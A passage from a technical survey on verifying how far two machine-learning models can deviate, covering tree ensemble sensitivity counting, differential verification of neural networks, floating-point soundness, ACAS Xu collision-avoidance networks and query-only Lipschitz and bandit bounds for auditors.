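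Chen and colleagues already use this trick to compare the scores of two classes within one classifier. Devos and colleagues state the general problem for two models, each with its own input, and let the user restrict the inputs. If the two inputs are required to be equal, solving this problem gives the maximum deviation.

Their experiment with handwritten digits also has this form. They used a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 5, which scores each digit separately, and calculated how far one digit's score could exceed another's near a given image. With 10 seconds for each bound, they proved the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image in 99% of cases. But as in the earlier tests, each search covered only a small neighbourhood.

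For two random forests, the method measures deviation in probability because forests average probabilities. The trees of a boosted classifier usually sum to log-odds, so the deviation between two boosted classifiers would be in log-odds. A bound on that deviation also bounds the difference in probability, as it does for two logistic additive models.

### Counting the affected inputs

The maximum deviation measures the largest disagreement but not how common large disagreements are. Two recent papers on fairness try to measure how widespread a fault is. Both check one ensemble on pairs of inputs, whereas the maximum deviation compares two models on the same input.

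*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions where a small change to sensitive features, such as race or age, can change the output by more than a set amount. The thresholds in the trees divide the input space into cells. In the paper's example, two trees produce nine cells. Crossing one threshold of the sensitive feature raises the output from −15 to 70 in one place, so two of the nine cells are sensitive to a change of more than 80.

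Real ensembles have too many cells to count exactly, so the tool XCount estimates the count by random sampling. The user chooses the accuracy and the confidence. In the tests, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. Suppose a regulator allows at most 1% of cells to be sensitive, and the estimate is 0.85%. If the estimate is within 10% of the true share, the true share is at most about 0.94%.

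The team tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten data sets, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, it solved 1,552 (49%), while the next best tool solved 721. Counting is therefore much faster than it was, but many ensembles in practical use have more than 100 trees.

The count also weights all cells equally. A cell could cover thousands of applicants or a combination of features that never occurs, so 1% of cells need not contain 1% of applicants. Naik and colleagues describe an earlier tool that finds only one sensitive pair at a time but searches for pairs close to the data, which would make the result easier for an expert to judge.

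Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measure a share of inputs instead of a number of cells. Among inputs for which the model is sufficiently confident, they calculate the proportion whose label stays the same when the sensitive features change and the other features move slightly.

The BoxQTE method gives a logical solver a formula whose solutions are pairs of boxes that contain a violation. From each pair, it works out the whole region of unfairly treated inputs, which gives much more information than a single counterexample. It can stop at any time and return upper and lower bounds on the proportion of such inputs. The paper also adapts a method from work on neural networks, but this was slower and gave only lower bounds. It tests both methods on five widely used data sets.

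A similar count would be useful for comparing two models. The exact version of Naik and colleagues' calculation makes two copies of an ensemble, changes the sensitive features in one and subtracts the other. Replacing one copy with the reference model and keeping the inputs the same should give the number of cells where the two models differ by more than the tolerance, though the paper does not try this. In the two-tree lending example, the thresholds at debt ratios of 40% and 50% and incomes of 40, 60 and 100 thousand make 12 cells. The deviation reaches its maximum of 0.3 in two cells and exceeds 0.2 in seven, so a lender with a tolerance of 0.2 would find that the models differ too much in more than half of the cells.

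## Comparing two neural networks

Wei and colleagues left the comparison of two neural networks to future work, but other researchers had already started on it because developers often compress a network before installing it on a phone, a sensor or an aircraft. They may round its weights (quantization) or set some of them to zero (pruning). They usually then check that the smaller network is about as accurate as the original on test data. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) presents a program that gives a guaranteed bound on how far the two networks' outputs can differ for any input in a region.

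Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to the weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron outputs this sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Two networks f and f₀ are epsilon-equivalent on a certification set C if |f(x) − f₀(x)| < ε for every x in C. When D is the absolute difference, this means that the maximum deviation is below ε. A program that decides epsilon-equivalence can therefore find the maximum deviation by trying different values of ε.

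Some developers care only about the predicted label. Two classifiers agree on the top class if, for every x in C, both give their highest score to the same class.

Two networks can have similar outputs but different labels, or the same label but very different outputs. If one network gives "approve" a probability of 0.51 and "refuse" 0.49, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, their outputs differ by only 0.02 but their labels differ. If one gives "approve" 0.6 and the other gives it 0.99, they agree on the label but their outputs differ by 0.39.

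### Why deciding equivalence is hard

For ReLU networks, deciding either kind of equivalence is coNP-complete. Finding an input on which the networks differ too much is therefore NP-complete. It is NP-hard, but anyone can quickly check a proposed input by running both networks on it. There is no known quick check for the claim that no such input exists.

The reason is that ReLU networks can represent logical formulas. Take a formula with 13 clauses of three conditions each, like the one in the proof for tree ensembles. Let each input x run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and build a network as follows:

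1. For a clause with conditions a, b and c, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if any of the conditions is true and 0 if all three are false. If a condition requires x to be false, use 1 − x.
2. Add up the 13 results. For each input, subtract 13 × (x − ReLU(2x − 1)), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. This penalty is large enough that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total.
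3. Output ReLU(total − 12).

If some input satisfies the whole formula, the total reaches 13 and the network outputs 1, so its maximum deviation from a network that always outputs 0 is 1. Otherwise the total never exceeds 12, the output is always 0, and the maximum deviation is 0. It is therefore hard even to tell whether two networks are identical.

The construction also works for labels. The network's output becomes the score for "approve", and "refuse" gets a constant score of 0.5. Unless some input satisfies the formula, the network then agrees with one that always refuses. Earlier work had settled the complexity of epsilon-equivalence, but the complexity of top-class agreement was open until *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved that the problem is coNP-complete.

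An exact answer is still possible in principle. A ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron switches between zero and a positive output. A program can therefore split C until both networks are linear on every piece, then solve an easy problem on each. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits only where necessary and gives valid upper and lower bounds whenever it stops. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the method exists only as a minimal prototype so far.

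### Bounding the difference directly

Many programs can bound the output of a single network, so a simple way to compare two networks is to bound each one separately and subtract. Suppose the new network is f(x) = 3 ReLU(x), the reference is f₀(x) = 2.9 ReLU(x), and x lies between −1 and 1. The first output is between 0 and 3, and the second is between 0 and 2.9. From these ranges alone, the difference f(x) − f₀(x) could be anywhere from −2.9 to 3.

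The true difference is 0.1 × ReLU(x), which is between 0 and 0.1. A difference of −2.9 would require f to output 0 while f₀ outputs 2.9. That happens only if f receives an input of zero or less while f₀ receives 1, but both networks always receive the same input.

Paulsen and colleagues showed that this can fail even when the two networks are identical. They joined two copies of a network into one large network that outputs their difference, which is always zero, and tried to prove the copies equivalent using existing programs. ReluVal was still running after several hours, and DeepPoly cannot prove the result however long it runs. Their own program, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

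ReluDiff uses differential verification, which pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and carries a bound on their difference from layer to layer. For weighted sums, let u and u₀ be the values that enter a connection in the two networks, and w and w₀ the weights. Then:

w·u − w₀·u₀ = w·(u − u₀) + (w − w₀)·u₀

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. If the weights are nearly the same, the second term is small.

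The difference between the two networks' values after a ReLU always lies between zero and their difference before it. If both networks' inputs to the ReLU are certain to be positive, the difference stays the same, and if both are certain to be negative, it becomes zero.

In the example, x is the same in both networks, so the difference is zero before and after the ReLU. The output weights are 3 and 2.9, and ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1. The difference between the outputs is therefore 3 × 0 + 0.1 × ReLU(x), which has an exact range of 0 to 0.1.

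The bound is looser if an earlier weight also changes. Suppose the reference is 2.9 ReLU(0.9x):

| Stage | New network | Reference | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −1 to 1 | −0.9 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| After the ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Output | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2.61 | −0.3 to 0.39 |

The true range is 0 to 0.39, so the upper bound is exact but the lower one is too low. Splitting the inputs at zero fixes this. For negative x both outputs are zero, and for positive x the difference before the ReLU is between 0 and 0.1, which gives a final range of 0 to 0.39.

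### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

ReluDiff bounds the difference between two networks' outputs over a region of inputs. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, the program checks some actual inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it compares the two networks' gradients to choose which input feature to split, then repeats the process on the smaller regions. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digit recognition and human activity recognition. It proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other program proved more than 413.

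ReluDiff loses accuracy when its bounds don't settle whether a neuron's sum is positive. It then replaces a formula in terms of the inputs with two fixed numbers, and without the formula, errors can no longer cancel in later layers. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps more of the formula by using sloping bounds that depend on the inputs. It also introduces new variables for the differences at some hidden neurons, so that errors in those differences can partly cancel later.

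Their example is a small network with two inputs, compared with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with a new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On tests with 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

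### VeryDiff

Teuber and colleagues' program, VeryDiff, represents sets of values as zonotopes, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus multiples of several unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. Neurons can share unknowns, so anything they have in common cancels when the program subtracts one neuron's value from another's.

A weighted sum of such formulas is another formula of the same kind, so that step is exact. A ReLU that might be on or off needs an approximation with an extra unknown. For x between −1 and 1, VeryDiff would replace ReLU(x) with 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e, where e covers the error.

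For 3 ReLU(x) and 2.9 ReLU(x), subtracting two separate zonotopes gives a range of −1.5 to 1.55. This is about half as wide as the range from simple intervals, but still much wider than the true range, because each network has its own error term and the two terms do not cancel. VeryDiff therefore uses the same weighted-sum rule to calculate a third zonotope for the difference, which gives a range of −0.05 to 0.1, close to the true one.

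If the bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the region in half and repeats the calculation. This isn't guaranteed to settle every problem, but it settled more than competing programs did when the second network was a pruned version of the first. The table shows how many cases of epsilon-equivalence each program proved, with the median speedup on problems that both solved. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), a leading verifier for single networks, analyzed a network that combined the two.

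| Networks | Rival | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by the rival | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15.4 |
| Collision avoidance | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43.1 |
| Handwritten digits | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 516.9 |
| Handwritten digits | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

VeryDiff's totals vary because NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property. Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup of 516.9 may be exaggerated, since α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on one preparatory step. That tool also found more counterexamples for the digit networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. A developer could sensibly run both, using α,β-CROWN to look for a failure and VeryDiff to prove there is none.

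### Agreement on the top class

Bounding the difference directly did not help with top-class agreement and slowed the program down. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "approve" and "refuse", and its margin is the "approve" score minus the "refuse" score. If the program has proved that the new network's margin is at most 0.4 below the reference's, an applicant whose margin is 0.1 in the reference could have a margin of −0.3 in the new network and receive the opposite label. Top-class agreement has to hold even when the reference's margin is almost zero, so a bound of 0.4 on the difference does not prove it.

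The same bound is useful if the property covers only applicants for whom the reference has a margin of at least 0.6. The new network's margin for these applicants is then at least 0.2, so both networks assign the same label.

Teuber and colleagues turn this into a property based on confidence, called δ-Top-1 equivalence. The new network must choose the same class as the reference whenever the reference gives its top class a probability of at least δ, regardless of the new network's own confidence. Classifiers commonly compute these probabilities from their scores with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

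A confidence threshold implies a minimum margin. If the top class has a probability of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ, so the top score exceeds each of the others by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If the new network never reduces a margin by as much as 2.2, it chooses the same class as the reference on every input where the reference is at least 90% confident.

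With more than two classes, the margin test also admits some less confident predictions. In a ten-class network, a class whose score is 2.2 higher than each of the other nine can have a probability of only 0.5. The program may therefore fail to prove some true equivalences, but any equivalence it does prove is correct.

The team tested this property on networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks must respond extremely fast, which makes pruning attractive. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The median speedup was 324.5, but it covers only the problems that both programs solved, which number 18 at most. The difference in the number of proofs is better evidence that the method extends what developers can verify.

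For three networks, both programs could prove agreement only where the reference was at least 99.99999% confident, so these proofs guarantee very little. Even at a lower threshold, the property does not cover inputs on which the reference is unsure, and these may include the rare cases that a certification set is meant to capture. The property also relies on the reference's confidence. Teuber and colleagues accept this because the reference is already trusted, but a network that is accurate on average can still be overconfident about unusual inputs.

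### Why the networks have to be similar

Differential verification needs two networks with the same number of layers and a sensible way to pair their neurons. It can handle pruned networks by treating each missing neuron as one whose weights are all zero. The two networks' weights also have to be similar, because the second term in the weighted-sum rule and the errors from the ReLUs both grow as the weights differ more.

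Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can give a loose bound even when the networks behave identically. Suppose both compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but with their two hidden neurons in opposite order. Pairing the neurons by position matches ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x), and for x between −1 and 1 this bounds the difference between the outputs only to between −2 and 2. Bounding each network separately gives the same range, although the true difference is always zero. Networks trained from different random starting points typically differ in neuron order and in many other ways.

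The method therefore suits updates better than replacements. It might give a useful bound on how far the new version deviates when a manufacturer retrains the network in an approved medical device starting from its old weights, but it probably would not give a useful bound to a hospital comparing networks from two different suppliers.

If the reference is a small decision tree, an ordinary verifier is enough. As with additive models, it only has to bound the network's highest and lowest outputs within each leaf, so a tree with eight leaves requires 16 bounds. These bounds may not be exact, but they don't lose any correlation between two networks, because only one network is involved.

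### How large the networks can be

Recent papers on related problems show what size of network is practical. Two of them study global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs to produce similar outputs from the same network. A program for this must also follow two calculations at once, but both use the same weights.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extended VeryDiff to this problem. Its largest networks had up to 500 neurons in a layer, or six layers of 50, and accepted up to 561 input features. The best earlier program for the same property had handled 15 neurons. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the splitting step. Its program splits on whether a neuron's value is higher in the first calculation or the second, rather than on whether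 one neuron is on or off. This outperformed splitting on individual neurons in tests on 817 problems, including images of digits, objects and traffic signs.

A developer who has already proved a property of the original network, such as a limit on its output, may not need to bound the difference between the two networks. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, reuse the important steps of such a proof to check the same property for a pruned or quantized version. They tested this on collision-avoidance and digit-recognition networks. The guarantee covers only the chosen property, so the two networks may still differ in any way that property does not constrain.

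Verifiers for single networks can handle more neurons. Athavale and colleagues put the limit at thousands for robustness around a given input. An annual competition compares these verifiers. Eleven teams took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

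The 2026 competition also introduced a new version of the standard language for stating problems. Unlike the old version, it allows a single problem to refer to several networks. This should make it easier to create shared tests for equivalence, which would show more clearly how the specialised programs compare with the general ones.

For the largest models, "equivalence" usually has a narrower meaning. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) concerns whether implementations of one model in different software frameworks perform the same computation. Checking this can catch programming errors made while moving a model between frameworks, but it does not bound the difference between two models with different weights. For larger compressed networks, developers can use a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

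### Proofs about a different calculation

All these proofs treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers. A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of operations matters. In the usual 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Graphics processors split large sums into parts and may add them in a different order each time.

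Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a proof about a network can fail entirely because of how a computer carries out the arithmetic. They built networks that worked normally in some computing environments and gave mostly wrong answers in others, depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed this hidden behaviour in at least some of the networks. Several of the verifiers were designed so that their own rounding errors could not invalidate their conclusions about the ideal network, but those conclusions may not hold for the network people actually run, because rounding makes it a different function.

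How much this matters depends on who built the network. Rounding errors are usually tiny in an honestly built network, so a lender with a tolerance of 0.05 could allow for them by demanding a proven bound of 0.04. An auditor cannot rely on such a margin if the builder had a reason to cheat, because the builder can make the hidden change as large as they want. Szász and colleagues think a verifier could give a valid guarantee if the computer always performed the same operations in the same order and the verifier followed them exactly, but they do not offer a program that does this.

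Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's limits very slightly, so one program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could be marked correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the original limits exactly. They still gave full points if the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, but did not treat such a counterexample as evidence against another program's proof.

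### Collision-avoidance networks and their tables

The collision-avoidance networks in these tests come from a real attempt to replace a trusted system that is not a neural network. That system, ACAS Xu, tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. According to *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), it uses seven inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It selects one of five advisories: no turn, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

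The original design of ACAS Xu looks up each advisory in a large table. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that engineers calculate such tables by finding the best solution to a mathematical model of aircraft encounters. But the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a replacement that needs about 3 megabytes. It consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

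The table is a natural reference model, and engineers have compared networks with it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that networks performed about as well as the table in simulations. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* adjusts a network until it gives the table's advisory in part of the input space.

A formal comparison could use the same idea as the method for decision trees. If the system always uses the nearest entry in the table, the reference is constant within a box around each entry. A verifier can then check whether the network gives the table's advisory everywhere in each box. With five scores of four bytes per entry, a 2-gigabyte table would have about 100 million boxes. But each box is small and has few dimensions, and many computers could check different boxes at once. Where a check fails, the aircraft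 could keep that part of the table and use it instead of the network.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a network's boundary between two advisories can cut through a box at any angle. A reasonable test might therefore also accept the advisory from a neighbouring box. *Reluplex* (2017), an early paper on verifying these networks, notes that their smoother output can sometimes work better than the table.

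Checking one advisory at a time also leaves out how the aircraft move. A wrong turn may do no harm if the next advisory corrects it, and several small deviations in a row may lead to a collision. Some researchers therefore analyse the networks together with the equations of motion. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* verified in this way that two simplified open-source systems were safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* found that the compressed networks from an early version of ACAS Xu were not.

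## What can be guaranteed from queries alone

The methods for trees, additive models, ensembles and networks all use the model's internal parts, such as its leaves, curves or weights. Many auditors never see these. A court that uses a proprietary tool like COMPAS, or a hospital that rents a risk model from a supplier, can only query the model, which means submitting an input and looking at the output.

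Any query gives a lower bound on the maximum deviation, because the maximum is at least as large as the deviation observed. A safety guarantee requires an upper bound, and queries alone cannot provide a useful one.

### Models that no query tells apart

Suppose an auditor queries a supplier's model on a million inputs and it matches the reference every time. Another model could match on the same million inputs and give a completely different output on one the auditor didn't query. The auditor's records would be identical for both models, so no calculation from them can rule out the second. The only upper bound left is the widest gap that the output scale allows. If the reference gives a probability of 0.1, for example, that gap is 0.9.

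Choosing the queries cleverly does not help. An auditor who picks each input based on earlier answers makes the same choices for both models as long as every answer matches the reference, and so misses the input where they differ. Picking inputs at random makes the choices unpredictable, but the region where the model deviates may be so small that the queries will almost certainly miss it.

If C is finite, trying every input would settle the matter, but there are usually far too many inputs.

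### Limiting how fast the deviation can change

The auditor needs some assurance that the deviation cannot leap up between two queries. Let h(x) be the deviation at input x. It has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y:

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest change in any feature. With L = 1, moving every feature by up to 1% of its range changes the deviation by at most 0.01. If D is the absolute difference between the two models' outputs, and the models have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the deviation has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₁ + L₂.

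Each query now also bounds the deviation at nearby inputs. If L = 1 and the deviation at some input is 0.03, it is at most 0.13 anywhere within 0.1 of that input. To find the maximum to within 0.1, the auditor can divide the input space into boxes with sides of 0.2 and query the centre of each. Five boxes span the range of each feature, so d features take 5^d queries. With L = 10, the sides shrink to 0.02 and the number of queries rises to 50^d.

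| Features | Queries with L = 1 | Queries with L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 312.5 million |
| 10 | 9.8 million | About 10¹⁷ |

No arrangement of fewer queries can guarantee this accuracy. To see why when L = 1, consider the 5^d inputs whose features each equal 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. No query can be within 0.1 of more than one of them. With fewer than 5^d queries, at least one of these inputs is therefore more than 0.1 from every query, and the deviation there could exceed 0.1 even if it was zero at every query.

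Decision trees have no Lipschitz constant, because their outputs jump at the edges of leaves. If the reference is a tree, the auditor can treat each leaf separately, since the reference is constant inside it. In the lending example, suppose a supplier can prove that its secret model has L = 1 when both features are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Covering the reference tree's three leaves takes 5, 5 and 20 boxes with sides of 0.2, and each box needs one query. Thirty queries therefore give the maximum deviation to within 0.1, even though the lender knows nothing else about the supplier's model.

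### Finding the worst case and proving it is the worst

A search can find the worst input early and still take a long time to prove that nothing is worse. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) separates the two tasks. The simple regret is the gap between the true maximum and the highest value found. An error certificate is a proven upper bound on the simple regret. The paper's motivating example is a nuclear engineering calculation in which a higher output means a greater hazard, so a safety authority may demand a proven limit on the worst case.

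The algorithm is a form of branch and bound. It queries the centre of a region and adds L times the distance from the centre to the edge to get an upper bound for the whole region. It then splits the region with the highest upper bound and repeats. The table shows these steps for an invented example with one feature and L = 1.

| Range of the feature | Deviation at the centre | Upper bound for the range |
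|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.35 | **0.475** |

After five queries, the maximum lies between 0.35 and 0.475, so the error certificate is 0.125. The program will never split the range from 0 to 0.5 again, because the function's upper bound there is below a value already found.

Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to reach accuracy ε is roughly proportional to

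∫ dx / (max h − h(x) + ε)^d

where the integral covers all of C. Inputs with a deviation far below the maximum add little to the total, and inputs close to the maximum add a lot. With ten features and ε = 0.1, a region at the maximum contributes 10¹⁰ per unit of volume, while a region 0.4 below it contributes 1,024.

The safest possible model, one identical to the reference, is therefore among those that need the most queries to certify to a given accuracy. Its deviation is zero everywhere, so the first query finds the maximum. But because every input is at the maximum, the integral is as large as it can be, and proving that no input deviates more takes a full grid of queries.

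The same lower limit on the number of queries applies even if the auditor has correctly guessed the whole function, because the certificate must hold for every function that fits the answers and the Lipschitz constant, and guessing correctly does not rule out the others. The one exception is when the auditor knows the function's smallest possible Lipschitz constant exactly. Bachoc and colleagues give an example with two or more features where two queries are then enough, but they consider such knowledge unrealistic.

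### Where the constant comes from

Queries cannot establish L either. The steepest slope between two queried inputs gives only a lower bound on L, because the model could be steeper somewhere that was not queried. L has to come from someone with access to the model's internals. A supplier might design the network to keep L small, or calculate L from the weights.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks, so they turn to upper bounds. Their basic method, AutoLip, finds the most that each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and multiplies these factors together. The product is usually too high because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. An improved version, SeqLip, accounts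 for some of this misalignment by considering neighbouring layers in pairs.

They tested both on small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a fine grid search comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | AutoLip | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For the ten-layer network, the SeqLip bound is 144 times the grid-search value. With two inputs, the number of queries grows with the square of the constant, so an auditor who relied on this bound would need about 21,000 times as many queries as the network requires. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux calculated an approximate upper bound of 5.45 million. A constant that large is useless to an auditor because it would allow the output to change completely between two images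 that look the same.

Better bounds exist for some networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents LipSDP, a method based on a type of convex optimization, and reports bounds that nearly match the true Lipschitz constant for networks trained on handwritten digits.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that no fast method can tightly estimate the Lipschitz constant of every network unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three-layer networks, even estimating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. The network built from a logical formula, which showed that equivalence is hard to decide, also shows why. It outputs 0 everywhere unless some input satisfies the formula,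 so its Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the formula has no solution. An estimate within a fixed factor would also be zero in exactly that case, so it would reveal whether the formula has a solution.

Anyone who can read the weights would usually do better to run a verifier on them directly. A known constant is most useful when a supplier keeps the weights secret but lets a trusted third party check the constant.

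### The bandit argument for interpretable models

Wei and colleagues use results about queries to argue that interpretability makes the maximum deviation easier to find. The results come from research on multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts. Here each input is a machine, and its payout is the difference between the two models' outputs. The outputs may be noisy, so querying the same input twice can give different answers.

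The argument needs a more general definition of smoothness. A function is c-Lipschitz of order β if its outputs at x and y differ by at most c × (distance)^β. Order 1 gives the ordinary Lipschitz definition. When distances are below 1, a lower order allows sharper changes.

Wei and colleagues then assume that an interpretable function is easy to divide into a few pieces, each Lipschitz with constant c. In a decision tree, the pieces are the leaves, and c is zero because the output is constant within each leaf. A linear model is a single piece, with c equal to its slope. They do not make this assumption about a black box.

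For two black boxes, they take a bound from the literature on an algorithm called hierarchical optimistic optimization. After q queries, the simple regret r satisfies:

r ≤ O((ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2)))

The O means that the bound holds up to an unspecified constant factor. The near-optimality dimension v measures how much of C is almost as bad as the worst case. To find v, we count how many non-overlapping balls of radius ε fit among the inputs where the function is within about ε of its maximum. If this count grows like (1/ε)^v as ε shrinks, the dimension is v. A function with one sharp peak has v = 0, and a broad plateau in ten features can have v = 10.

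For two interpretable models, the derivation has four steps:

1. Cut C along the boundaries of both models' pieces. If the models have m₁ and m₀ pieces, this gives at most m₁ × m₀ overlaps. Call the actual number π.
2. Within each overlap, the difference between the models is Lipschitz. Its constant is at most twice the larger of the two models' constants, and its order β is the smaller of their orders.
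3. Spend q/π queries on each overlap. A function of order β on d features has a near-optimality dimension of at most d/β.
4. Substitute d/β for v, and take the largest regret over all the overlaps.

The result is:

r ≤ O((π/q)^(β/(d + 2β)))

If only one of the models is interpretable, Wei and colleagues use the bound for two black boxes, because the other could be arbitrarily rough. They conclude that interpretability reduces the regret, since π is small for simple models and v may be much larger than d/β for black boxes.

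### How far the bandit bounds go

A regret bound with an unknown constant cannot certify the maximum deviation. Suppose two interpretable models have ten features and order 1, and a million queries on a single piece have found a deviation of 0.2. The regret is then at most K × (1/1,000,000)^(1/12), or about 0.32K, for some unknown K. If K is 1, the maximum deviation is at most 0.52. If K is 3, the upper bound is above 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Bachoc and colleagues point out that, with one exception, the bandit papers they review do not address certification.

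The bound also falls very slowly as queries increase. With ten features and order 1, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the bound takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many queries. Noise accounts for part of this increase. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, halving the bound with queries on a grid takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many, which is still far too many for most auditors.

For noisy answers, better algorithms are unlikely to help much in the worst case. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) describes a proven lower limit on the total regret, the sum of the shortfalls over all queries. Averaged over q queries, this limit is q^(−1/(d + 2)), the same slow rate as for order 1. Total regret differs from simple regret, but *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that one can be minimized if and only if the other can.

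The comparison between black boxes and interpretable models is also uneven, because the bound for interpretable models uses the worst possible value of v, while the bound for black boxes leaves v unspecified. The table shows how many times more queries it takes to halve each bound with ten features, ignoring the logarithm.

| Pair of models | Exponent | Increase in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, order 1 | 1/12 | 4,096 |
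| Black boxes, one sharp peak (v = 0) | 1/2 | 4 |
| Black boxes, broad plateau (v = 10) | 1/12 | 4,096 |
| Black boxes, rougher surface (v = 20) | 1/22 | 4.2 million |

The black boxes can therefore have a much better bound than the interpretable pair. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010), which introduced the algorithm, shows that this favourable case does not depend on the number of features. If the function has finitely many peaks and the searcher knows how sharply it falls away from them, the total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries.

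The bandit bound is far too pessimistic for the simplest interpretable models. For two decision trees, one noise-free query in each overlapping pair of leaves is enough to find the exact maximum deviation, and the lending example needs only six queries. The bound is mainly useful for models without an exact method, such as trees with a curved function in each leaf.

Wei and colleagues derive these results for the plain difference between two outputs, and warn that no such guarantee holds if D is a polynomial or an exponential. Their warning is stricter than necessary for probabilities. The squared difference changes at most twice as fast as the difference itself, so it is still Lipschitz, with a constant of the same order.

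The argument is strongest on the boundaries between pieces. An auditor who knows where a model's output jumps can search each side separately, as in the thirty-query example, whereas a black box's output may jump anywhere. But this advantage comes from knowing the boundaries and how steep the function is between them, and Wei and colleagues include both in their definition of an interpretable function.

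### What a random sample can prove

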